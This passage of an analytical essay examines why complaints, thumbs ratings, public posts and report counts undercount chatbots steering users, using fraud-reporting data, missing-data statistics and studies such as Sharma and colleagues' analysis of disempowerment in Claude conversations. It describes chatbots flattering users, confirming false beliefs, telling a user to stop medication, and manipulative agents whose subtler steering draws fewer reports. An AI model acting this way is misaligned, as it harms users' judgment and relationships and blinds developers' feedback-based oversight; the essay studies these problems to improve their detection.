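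Complaint rates also vary widely by type of fraud. In Anderson's surveys, 61% of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy complained to somebody other than family and friends, compared with fewer than 20% of people who had bought fraudulent computer repairs or credit card insurance. About 20% of debt-relief victims went to an agency or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. An unauthorised charge is easy to recognise on a bank statement, whereas a buyer whose slimming pill fails is left wondering whether she took it properly. Mara's position is closer to that buyer's.

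Romance scams and similar frauds seem the closest match to Mara's case, but Morgan found that their victims went to the police more often than victims of any other type of fraud. The share was 37% for what she calls relationship and trust fraud, which includes false romances and fraudsters who pose as relatives. Shame evidently did not silence all of these victims, but those who reported had lost $6,830 on average, and the police had a criminal to look for.

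In Morgan's survey, 77% of victims told family or friends. Morgan also reports that 36% told only family or friends, while 64% told someone else as well. Those two figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the 77%, which means about 28% of all victims told only family or friends. If steered users behave similarly, their friends and relatives know about many cases that never reach the company.

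### Which victims are missing

Raval found that people who complain are not typical of those who don't, which makes low reporting a bigger problem. After he adjusted for income, education and other differences between neighbourhoods, complaints per victim were 61% lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in an entirely Hispanic area than in one with no Hispanic residents.

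Raval tested whether people in these areas simply lacked information. If so, the gap should have shrunk in cases with large losses, where victims knew what had happened and had reason to look up where to complain. It did not disappear, and for Black areas it was larger. Distrust of government did not fit the evidence either, since Black and Hispanic Americans expressed at least as much trust in officials as white Americans did, and complaints to the non-governmental Better Business Bureaus showed the same pattern. Raval leans towards explaining the gap by a weaker sense of belonging to society in general, though he calls the evidence limited.

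His figures are for neighbourhoods, so they do not prove that individual Black or Hispanic victims complain less. Anderson surveyed individuals and found lower complaint rates among Latinos, but the overall differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant.

Differences in who complains can hide where the harm is. Heavily Black communities sent in only slightly more complaints per resident than others. When Raval gave more weight to complaints from areas where victims seldom complain, the estimated fraud rate in heavily Black communities was more than three times that in communities with few Black residents.

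Different complaint channels also attract different people. Raval's later work shows that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, draws a much larger share of its complaints from highly educated areas than the FTC does. A chatbot developer could likewise get different, inaccurate pictures of its users from its support inbox and from Reddit posts.

In a plan for reducing fraud in Black and Hispanic communities, the FTC proposed visiting areas with few complaints to find out what problems people there had. A chatbot company could do something similar by contacting users who never leave feedback.

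### How far the comparison with fraud holds

Some differences suggest that steered users complain less than fraud victims. Fraud usually leaves a payment with a date, an amount and a recipient, and a complaint may bring the money back. In England and Wales, victims were fully reimbursed in 2.1 million of the roughly 3 million incidents that involved a loss. Mara has no bill to dispute, and the company cannot give her back the relationship. Fraud is also a familiar crime, whereas she would have to explain from scratch what she thinks the chatbot did.

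Other differences suggest feedback would be more common. A thumbs-down takes a second with a button already on the screen, while a complaint to an agency can take an evening. The rates for complaints to the company, 30% and 42%, are therefore a better guide to how much feedback a developer might get than the rates for agencies. They still apply only to people who knew they had a grievance, so they are probably too high for steered users as a whole.

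Fraud researchers, unlike chatbot developers, also have regular surveys that ask the public about fraud whether or not they reported it. Even with these surveys, estimates of losses vary widely. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), put reported losses for 2024 at over $12 billion and the true total at up to $195.9 billion. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reports that the agency's estimates of the true loss for older adults alone ran from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method. Any similar correction for underreported steering would have to start from much poorer data.

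### Complaints and lawsuits about chatbots

The FTC also receives complaints about chatbots, but not many. Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain the complaints about ChatGPT from about a year, and there were 93, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Some of the 93 were about scams or subscriptions that were hard to cancel. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counts about 200 complaints in the agency's database against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

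Very few of the complaints describe anything like steering. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven that allege a chatbot caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. These are extreme cases, and an allegation does not establish that the chatbot was the cause. We also can't tell much from the small number about how common milder steering is, since few people who regret a chatbot's advice would think to report it to an agency that deals with scams.

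It is more informative to ask who came forward, and whether the user still believed what the chatbot had encouraged. The following cases come from *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* and from a second Gizmodo article:

| What happened to the user | Who made it known | Did the user still believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A son had a "delusional breakdown", and ChatGPT told him to stop his medication | His mother, to the FTC | Unclear |
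| A user in their sixties came to believe that they were a target for assassination | The user, to the FTC | Apparently not |
| A man stopped eating and doubted that the people around him were real | The man, to CBC News | No |
| A New York accountant became convinced that he lived in a simulation | The man, to the press | No, the delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions |

The user in their sixties had apparently stopped believing in the assassins before complaining. This is an inference, based on the fact that someone who still feared assassins would be more likely to call the police than to complain to a consumer agency about ChatGPT. So all three users who spoke for themselves seem to have stopped believing before they did so. In the fourth case, the user's mother spoke up, and she was the one who saw his state as a breakdown.

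Support groups collect cases in a similar way. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after someone close to him had a breakdown linked to a chatbot. The group gathers accounts from former believers and families. Allan Brooks, who helps run it, spent weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough, and gave up the idea after he asked Google's Gemini about it. Users who still believe in a breakthrough like his have no reason to look for a support group.

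Lawsuits include chat records, which complaints usually lack. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August after finding his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. OpenAI denies responsibility. That November, the families of four people who had died and three surviving users made similar claims in seven more suits. Brooks was one of those three users. His case therefore appears in a lawsuit, a support group and the press, and adding up the three kinds of report would count him more than once.

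Lawyers also choose their cases. They need a serious injury, a client willing to go public and records that connect the injury to the product. Lawsuits are therefore better documented than ratings or complaints, but the plaintiffs are less typical of steered users.

Mara's case would probably not appear on any of these lists. She has no delusion that could collapse, and her friends may think she was right to leave. Tom has the most reason to object, but he never saw the conversation and does not know there is anything to complain about.

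### Public posts as a sample

Posts on social media reach developers faster than lawsuits do and may draw far more attention. They helped expose the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. But posts are selected twice, first by users who decide a conversation is worth publishing and then by other people who decide it is worth sharing.

Both favour funny, gross or absurd answers that fit on one screen. If a chatbot calls a plainly terrible business idea brilliant, anybody can see the fault in a few seconds and laugh at it. To see the fault in Mara's conversation, a reader would need all ten exchanges and would have to notice that the operation doesn't come up again after the first. Mara would also have to publish details of her relationship under a name her friends might recognise.

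Popular posts usually show a fault that the user saw immediately, and a user who laughs at an answer has probably not been steered by it. Such posts can still be useful evidence, because a model that praises an absurd plan may also praise a plausible one, and developers can test for that. The number of posts is much less useful, because one joke can inspire hundreds of imitations, and some users tell the chatbot to give a ridiculous answer and leave that instruction out of the screenshot.

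Posts also come from a minority, since even the keen early users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey mostly kept their feedback inside ChatGPT.

### The protests over GPT-4o

The loudest public feedback about a chatbot so far came from users who wanted OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested on Reddit and X, many describing GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

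These users may have lost something that was good for them. Some had relied on GPT-4o for company during an illness or for help with anxiety, and others preferred its writing style. They knew their own lives better than outsiders did, and OpenAI had at first removed the model without warning. Their distress does not show that the model manipulated them, since people are also upset when a good therapist retires.

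The protests could also be a sign of dependence. GPT-4o had a history of flattering users, and flattery can make people attached. A user who had come to prefer the chatbot to her friends, and would regret this if she saw it clearly, would protest as sincerely as a user it had helped.

Both accounts are probably true of different people, but we can't tell the proportions from the posts, because people of either kind would write the same things. It would help to know how these users were doing some months later, including whether they were lonelier and whether they still wanted the model back. OpenAI's decision in August to restore GPT-4o only for paying subscribers offered a partial test. Comparing subscribers with other users would need care, because the most attached users were presumably the most willing to pay.

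Hirschman used a third term, loyalty, for the attachment that makes customers complain instead of leaving. Loyalty fits the protesters well and explains why public feedback can be lopsided. People who missed GPT-4o had a clear demand and each other's support. A user it had steered, who was better off without it, had nothing to demand once it was gone. If Mara had still been confiding in GPT-4o that August, she might well have joined the protest to bring it back.

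## What a count of reports can and cannot show

Even if few steered users complain, a developer might hope that complaints rise and fall with the amount of steering. Suppose a company adds a button to its chatbot for reporting that a conversation pushed the user towards something, and counts the reports each month. If each conversation has a different user, the expected count is:

expected reports = N × [p × n × f + (1 − p) × r]

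Here N is the number of conversations and p is the share in which the chatbot steers the user. A steered user notices with probability n, and a user who notices has probability f of blaming the chatbot and reporting it. Users who were not steered send mistaken reports at rate r, perhaps because they disliked fair advice. For simplicity, steered users who notice nothing are assumed to send no reports.

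The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Steered share (p) | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that a steered user notices (n) | 10% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a user who notices reports it (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Rate of mistaken reports (r) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| True reports | 20 | 10 |
| Mistaken reports | 495 | 490 |
| All reports | 515 | 500 |

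Steering has doubled, but reports have fallen by 3%. Having employees read every report and discard the mistaken ones wouldn't help. Even if they did this perfectly, the count would fall from 20 to 10, and steering would seem to have halved.

These are expected values. A real monthly count of about 515 would typically vary by 20 or so through chance alone, so a drop of 15 could easily be chance. With 100 million conversations, the expected drop would be 1,500 and the chance variation only about 230. The company could then be confident that reports had fallen, but it would still be wrong to conclude that steering had fallen.

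### When true reports fall

The number of true reports is N × p × n × f. If N and f stay the same while steering rises from p₁ to p₂ and noticing changes from n₁ to n₂, true reports fall when:

p₂ × n₂ < p₁ × n₁, or equivalently n₂ / n₁ < p₁ / p₂

When steering doubles, the share that users notice therefore has to fall by more than half for reports to decline. In the example, that share had to drop below 5%, and it dropped to 2.5%. A small rise in steering is much easier to hide. If steering grows by a tenth, the share noticed only has to fall by just over 9%, for example from 10% to 9%.

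The total can fall even when true reports rise, because users who are steered no longer belong to the group that sends mistaken reports. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

expected reports = N × [r + p × (n × f − r)]

More steering increases the expected number of reports only if steered users are more likely to send a report than unsteered users, that is, if n × f is greater than r. In the "after" column, n × f and r are both 0.05%, so the company should expect 500 reports whether its chatbot steers nobody or everybody. If users noticed steering even less often, more steering would reduce the expected number of reports.

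### One count fits many explanations

Of these quantities, the company knows only N and the number of reports. Its 515 reports fit the "before" column, but they also fit a chatbot that steers 10% of users, of whom 1% notice, if the rate of mistaken reports is 0.055%. They also fit a chatbot that steers nobody, if that rate is 0.0515%.

Researchers who study other kinds of reports have the same problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that the number of incidents residents report is not enough to work out how readily they report them. Repeated reports of the same pothole could help, since they give some idea of how many people report a problem, but only one person can report what happened in a private conversation.

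A longer record doesn't solve the problem either. In disease surveillance, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) finds that models with different reporting probabilities can fit the same series of case counts almost equally well. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which covers tuberculosis in Brazil, concludes that researchers need outside information, such as complete counts for some places or periods. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a random sample of conversations checked for steering, whether or not the user complained.

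### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Conversations with thumbs ratings may not be a representative sample of all conversations. Even if reviewers read every rated conversation and correctly judged whether the chatbot had steered the user, their findings might not hold for the unrated ones. Whether they do depends on why some users rate and others don't.

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. If a faulty server deletes ratings at random, the data are "missing completely at random", and the surviving ratings are a fair sample of those that users gave. Or phone users may rate less often than laptop users, while steering has no effect on whether people rate within either group. Such data are "missing at random", and the company can correct for the imbalance by giving phone users' ratings more weight.

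If steering itself affects whether people leave a rating, even among otherwise similar users, the data are "missing not at random". To correct for this, the company would need to know how steering changes the chance of a rating, and it can't learn that from the rated conversations alone. Steering could make a rating more or less likely. Mara clicked the thumbs-up because she was grateful, but another steered user might have closed the chat without rating it.

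Suppose a chatbot steers 1% of a million users, and 0.1% of steered users leave a rating, compared with 1% of the others. Reviewers would find about 10 steered users among 9,910 rated conversations, or 0.1%, a tenth of the true share. If they treated these conversations as a random sample, their 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.19%. With 100 million users, it would run from about 0.095% to 0.107%. Neither interval contains the true value of 1%, because the larger dataset only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

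Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision from an identification problem. A larger sample reduces imprecision, but only better data can reduce an identification problem. He thinks the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

Surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic showed how badly a large sample can mislead. Two US surveys, with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses a week, asked adults whether they had received a first vaccine dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that both overestimated uptake compared with official figures, while a much smaller traditional poll was less biased. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a survey in India with around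 25,000 responses a week was typically no more accurate than a random sample of two people.

The designers of one of the US surveys object in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that this measure of bias does not show whether a survey can track trends. The point about trends is fair, because a survey that is always ten points too high still shows when uptake rises. But the trend is reliable only while the bias stays roughly constant, and a new chatbot version could change who leaves ratings.

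### How wide the range can be

An analyst who doesn't want to guess why ratings are missing can work out the lowest and highest shares of steering that fit the data. Manski, who began the formal study of such bounds in 1989, fills in the missing cases with the two most extreme possibilities. Suppose that users rate 1% of conversations and reviewers find steering in 0.1% of those:

- If none of the unrated conversations involved steering, the overall share is 1% × 0.1% = 0.001%.
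- If all of them did, the overall share is 0.001% + 99% = 99.001%.

The gap between these bounds always equals the share of conversations without a rating, here 99 percentage points. Collecting more conversations does not narrow the gap unless a larger share of them are rated.

Such a range may be of little use, since nobody believes that a chatbot steers 99% of its users. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954 but later judged its results too wide to be useful. Manski replies that if the range is wide, researchers should accept that they cannot draw the conclusion they hoped for. They can narrow the range with further assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the result less credible.

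Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, show that one believable assumption can narrow the range of possible infection rates. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, New York 1.7% and Italy 1.2%. With no assumption about untested people, the range was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three. But doctors were mostly testing people with symptoms or known contacts, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. After also allowing for inaccurate tests, they got ranges of 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

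A chatbot company could make a similar assumption about code that fails to run. Users who hit an error have a reason to click the thumbs-down, so unrated conversations are probably no more likely than rated ones to contain broken code. If the same were true of steering, the overall share in the example could not exceed 0.1%. But the COVID-19 assumption was credible because symptoms sent people to get tested, and many steered users notice nothing that would prompt them to give a rating.

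The company could instead assume a limit on how strongly steering affects whether users leave a rating. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) takes this approach to infections and gets narrower but somewhat less credible ranges. If steered users are between a tenth as likely and ten times as likely as others to leave a rating, the true share in the example lies between about 0.01% and 1%. This range is much more useful than 0.001% to 99%, but the company would need evidence for the factor of ten.

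### What counts can still support

Report counts are better for detecting a possible problem than for measuring how common it is. The US government's vaccine safety system accepts reports from anyone, and CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* describes an unusually high number of reports as a "signal" that may lead to further studies. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that the reports it collects cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs. Some reports may also be duplicates, and the product may not have caused the reported event.

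Suppose the chatbot company's count jumps from 515 to 1,500 just after an update. Even if every steered user in the "before" column had noticed, there would be only 200 true reports and 695 in all. Something else must have changed, but not necessarily the amount of steering. A popular post about manipulative chatbots could have made users more willing to report, or led more of them to suspect fair advice. The company can check whether the rise began with the update or with the post, and read a sample of the reports. A flat count is much weaker evidence than a jump, since the example shows that steering can double without the count rising.

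The company would also have to verify reports before using their count as a minimum for the number of cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that, because people under-report AI harms, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The 515 reports in the "before" column do fall well below the 10,000 steered users. But if the chatbot had steered only 100 people in a million, there would have been about 500 mistaken reports alone.

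Reports can also reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says data from its voluntary reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers should not generally be used to determine trends, but may be very effective for identifying hazards. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people affected by an AI system should be able to report bad experiences to a body that looks for patterns in them. For instance, doctors using software that writes up appointments might discover that it makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule.

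For this purpose, one good report may be enough. If Mara wrote that the chatbot had stopped mentioning anything kind that Tom did, an engineer could test whether it does the same in other conversations about partners. The test could also show how common the fault is, which her report could not.

Harms that build up gradually are less likely to be discovered through reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that they seldom appear in incident databases, because these databases define an incident as a single event. Mara's conversation happened in one evening, but a user whose views shifted over six months of chats would have trouble saying what to report.

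### Comparing two versions

A company can learn something by comparing reports about two model versions if users report similarly on both. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for comparing groups of people that also works for model versions. Suppose a new version handles 10% of conversations but accounts for 17.5% of reports, which is 1.75 times its share. If users file at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm for this version as they do on average, its rate of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

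The company can conclude from a lower count that a version steers *less* only if it assumes that reports per case have not fallen. That assumption would be false if the steering had become subtler. In the invented example, reports per 100 steered users fall from about 5.2 to 2.5.

An A/B test does not remove the problem. Suppose the company randomly assigns a million conversations to each version, and the old version matches the "before" column and the new one the "after" column. The old version gets 515 reports and the new one 500, so the new version looks slightly better or at least no worse. Random assignment made the two groups of users alike at the start, and the new version did cause the drop in reports, but it did so by making steering harder to notice. Similarly, a drug that damaged the liver and also dulled the pain would look good in a trial that counted complaints of pain.

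The shopping trial by Sabour and colleagues hints at the same effect. The manipulative agent without a list of tactics drew fewer remarks about a hidden motive than the one with a list, though that difference may be due to chance, and it caused about as many harmful shifts.

The company could ask every user in both groups whether the chatbot had pushed them towards something. Even if everyone who had noticed the steering said so, the company would get 1,000 true reports about the old version and only 500 about the new one, which steers twice as many people.

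## Whether steered users rate their conversations higher

Steered users who don't notice the steering rarely complain, but some still leave a thumbs rating, as Mara did. If they click the thumbs-up more often than other users, a company that relies on ratings will mistake steering for good service. In *Who's in Charge?* (ICML 2026), Sharma and colleagues came close to testing whether they do by comparing the ratings of real conversations that looked risky with the average for all rated conversations.

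### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate three kinds of disempowerment potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | What creates it | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms doubtful beliefs or invents facts | It agrees that the user has uncovered a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
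| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to the chatbot | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

One conversation can show several kinds, and Mara's would probably show all three. The chatbot presented a guess about Tom's silences as fact, passed judgment on how he treated her and offered to write the message that ended the relationship. The scheme excludes delegation that has little to do with a person's values. Handing in a science essay that the chatbot wrote does not count, but handing in an ethics essay it wrote counts as mild action distortion potential.

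In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, Claude confirmed what users already believed more often than it invented facts, which was rare. The beliefs it confirmed were most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling. In conversations where the risk concerned value judgments, nearly all users asked for a moral verdict, and few disputed the one Claude gave.

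### How reliable the classification is

The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant to the study, such as requests for help with code. That left 110,233, or about 7%, for Opus to rate.

To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales covered the kinds of potential, and four covered circumstances that might increase the risk, such as a user's distress or attachment to the chatbot. Opus gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. Coming within one level is easy, because a model that always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe". An error of one level can also matter, because the later analysis of thumbs ratings depends on separating mild from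 moderate.

Estimates of rare problems are especially sensitive to mistakes. Opus rated 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations, as having severe reality distortion potential. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, that alone would account for about 1,100 cases. A check of 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low.

In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first filter also wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

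The differences between topics are harder to explain as errors. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Opus may misclassify personal conversations more often than technical ones, but the error rates would have to differ greatly to produce a gap this large.

Opus also searched the transcripts for signs that the distortion had taken effect (actualized disempowerment). It found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for action distortion in 0.018% (about 270), but none for value judgment distortion.

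### What the thumbs ratings showed

The researchers compared ratings using 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The overall positivity rate was 79.8%, and it was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of all three kinds. The paper charts these gaps but does not give percentages for them in its text. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it did not arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

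In conversations with actualized disempowerment, the positivity rate was again above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average for value judgment and action distortion.

The low rating for actualized action distortion mainly shows that people who tell a chatbot they regret following it also tend to click the thumbs-down. Opus could report a case only if the user had acted under Claude's influence and also expressed regret, resentment or a recognition that the action was not their own judgment, so users who acted and were pleased did not count. Anthropic's conclusion that users tend to rate such conversations poorly when they seem to have acted on what Claude wrote is therefore too broad. Mara acted on her chatbot's advice and thanked it, so her thumbs-up would not have raised the positivity rate for this group.

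The definition also affects the high rating for actualized reality distortion. Opus could count a case if a user thanked Claude for opening their eyes or said they were now convinced. Expressions of regret also counted but were not required. People who have just thanked a chatbot are likely to rate it well.

The result is still worrying for a developer. If Opus judged these beliefs correctly, the users came away believing something false and were pleased about it. Opus had to judge this from the transcript alone, which is easier when a user claims to be a prophet than when a user claims her partner neglects her.

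The low rating for actualized value judgment distortion deserves little weight. Opus found no cases of it among 1.5 million random conversations, and the researchers had no confirmed example to test the classification on.

### Other reasons for the higher ratings

The comparison pools 14 months of ratings, and the positivity rate for all rated conversations rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Disempowerment potential also became more common, particularly after May 2025, so the risky conversations came disproportionately from months with high ratings. If all of them had taken place in June 2025 or later, timing alone would put their positivity rate about three points above the 79.8% average. Sharma and colleagues could check for this effect by comparing conversations from the same month, but they do not report having done so.

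Self-selection could also produce a gap. When Claude users click a thumb, they share the full text of the conversation with Anthropic. Somebody who regrets a conversation about their marriage may prefer to close the window, whereas somebody with broken code has less to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users are pleased with 7,000 of 10,000 conversations on either topic:

| | Code | Marriage |
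|---|---|---|
| Pleased users | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of them who leave a thumbs-up | 2% | 2% |
| Displeased users | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of them who leave a thumbs-down | 1% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down received | 140 and 30 | 140 and 15 |
| Positivity rate | 82% | 90% |

In this example, users are equally satisfied with both kinds of conversation, but the ratings differ by eight points. The example is less likely because the pattern is consistent across subject areas, although the same thing could happen within a subject if risky conversations are more embarrassing than others.

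Even a real difference in satisfaction would not show how steered users rate their conversations, because disempowerment potential is only a risk, and many conversations that carry it presumably steer nobody. Suppose that risky conversations have a positivity rate of 85% and that one in ten of them steers the user. The rate among the other users would be about 94% if every steered user clicked the thumbs-down, and about 83% if they all clicked the thumbs-up. Both rates are plausible, so we can infer very little about steered users from the group's average.

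Each rating also covered the whole conversation up to when the user clicked. Researchers can't tell from it which answer pleased the user, how the user would have rated a more balanced answer, or what happened afterwards. Mara might have given her thumbs-up for the warmth of the chatbot's first reply, and she might have rated a fairer chatbot the same.

Sharma and colleagues argue that if users recognised and disliked disempowerment potential, they should rate conversations with that potential lower. The inference is reasonable, but self-selection among raters weakens it. The ratings are therefore better evidence that users do not reliably mark such conversations down than that users prefer them.

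### A trend seen only in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues could study changes over the year only in rated conversations. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause.

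Some of the increase may reflect changes in who leaves ratings and why. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users had less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations may have made up a larger share of those still rated. Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. Personal topics did become more common among rated conversations, but this shift can't explain the whole increase, because the potential also increased within those topics.

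The first filter passed about 22% of the rated conversations in its test, compared with 7% of the ordinary conversations in the random December sample. By August 2025, about 1% of rated conversations showed signs of actualized reality distortion, some 20 times the share in the December sample. The two sets cover different dates, and Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

The researchers also tested whether topics became more popular in months when they carried more risk. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development, where 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relationship. Any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other, so the mental health figure is weak evidence that users are drawn to risky conversations about their mental health. Software's share of rated conversations fell over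 the same period, which would help explain its negative correlation.

### Experiments that compare answers

Experimenters can control which kind of answer people get, without relying on volunteered ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compares sycophantic with non-sycophantic advice about conflicts between people. In two of its studies, participants who used the sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

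Cheng and colleagues then examined the advice for a possible reason. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view (p < 0.001 for both). Mara's chatbot similarly left out the operation. Cheng and colleagues' analysis was exploratory and does not prove that the omissions made participants reluctant to make up.

Reluctance to repair a conflict isn't always a sign of steering either, since some people really have been treated badly and would be right not to apologise. But the experiments show that people can rate an answer higher even though it makes them less inclined to mend a relationship. In Claude's thumbs ratings, by contrast, the more satisfied users may have differed from the others to begin with.

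Flattery is only one way to steer, and other ways may not raise ratings. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, advisers with a hidden objective did not earn higher helpfulness ratings than the neutral adviser, and some earned lower ratings for advice on purchases. Together, the experiments suggest that steering is most likely to earn better ratings when it pushes people further in a direction they already favour. Most of the reality distortion potential in Claude's conversations seems to have been of this kind, since Claude was usually confirming users' existing beliefs. A chatbot that pushes an unwanted product has to overcome some resistance, so it may get slightly fewer thumbs-up.

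### What a preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, since developers use such models as a reward signal. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it did not simply summarise thumbs ratings. They wanted to know whether it would still favour disempowering answers.

The researchers had Opus write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, such as by asking the chatbot to make a decision. Haiku answered each one ten times under instructions to be as validating and directive as possible. They kept the 360 conversations that most readily drew disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of these without those instructions, and Opus judged which answers were disempowering.

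The preference model picked its favourite from a varying number of answers, up to 32. If it liked disempowering answers, it would pick them more often as the choice grew. Suppose that half of all answers are disempowering and the preference model sees four at a time:

- If it always takes a disempowering answer when there is one, it picks one in 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, of cases.
- If it always avoids them when it can, it picks one only when all four are disempowering, which happens in 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of cases.
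- If it is indifferent, it picks one in 50% of cases, however many answers it sees.

The real preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Giving it more answers to choose from did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers it picked. This is some reassurance that the enthusiasm users showed in their ratings had not simply carried over into the preference model. But an indifferent reward signal does not correct a chatbot that already gives disempowering answers.

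The average could also hide opposite tendencies, such as a preference for firm instructions to tired parents and a dislike of conspiracy theories. Opus also sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason. The result may not hold for other companies' preference models, or for ordinary conversations, since the prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult.

### Whether users simply want to defer

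Users might rate these conversations highly because they wanted someone else to decide and the chatbot did. Anthropic describes users as active participants who ask what to do and usually accept the answer, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

One of the paper's examples supports the objection. A user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock, cannot concentrate and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both answers shown advise the user to eat first and then return to the report. One gives this advice as a series of orders, while the other adds that the user knows the situation best and asks which step sounds manageable. Opus classified the orders as disempowering, but the preference model scored them higher, at 0.84 against −0.14. The user would probably not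 object to the orders even after seeing how they worked. If many of the risky conversations were like this, their high ratings would not be worrying.

The objection is weaker for false beliefs. A person can sensibly let a chatbot choose the order of the day's chores, but someone who asks whether the neighbours are spying on them presumably wants a true answer. People's willingness to defer also depends on how they think the chatbot reached its answer. Mara may have wanted a verdict, but she would have assumed that the chatbot had considered everything she told it, so she did not agree to have the operation left out.

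Some users also disapprove of their own reliance on Claude. One group in the study told Claude that it was their only or main emotional outlet, and about half of them called this a problem but kept relying on it. This describes attachment more than steering, and it comes from a summary written by a language model. Still, it suggests that people can want something from a chatbot in the moment without endorsing it on reflection, and a thumbs rating records only the momentary preference.

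Researchers could separate knowing deference from steering by giving users more information or more time:

| Test | Expected result if users knowingly defer | Expected result if the chatbot steers them |
|---|---|---|
| Show users what the answer left out, then ask for a new rating | The rating barely changes | The rating falls |
| Show users that the chatbot takes the other person's side when that person tells the story | They still want its verdict | They trust the verdict less |
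| Ask users beforehand whether they want a verdict or help with thinking | Those who want a verdict rate firm answers higher, and the others do not | Even those who asked for help with thinking rate firm answers higher |
| Ask again months later | They regret following it no more often than users who got balanced answers | They regret following it more often |

Salvi and colleagues ran a version of the first test. They told users which books were sponsored, and only a minority of users changed their minds. A similar test on personal advice might well find both kinds of user.

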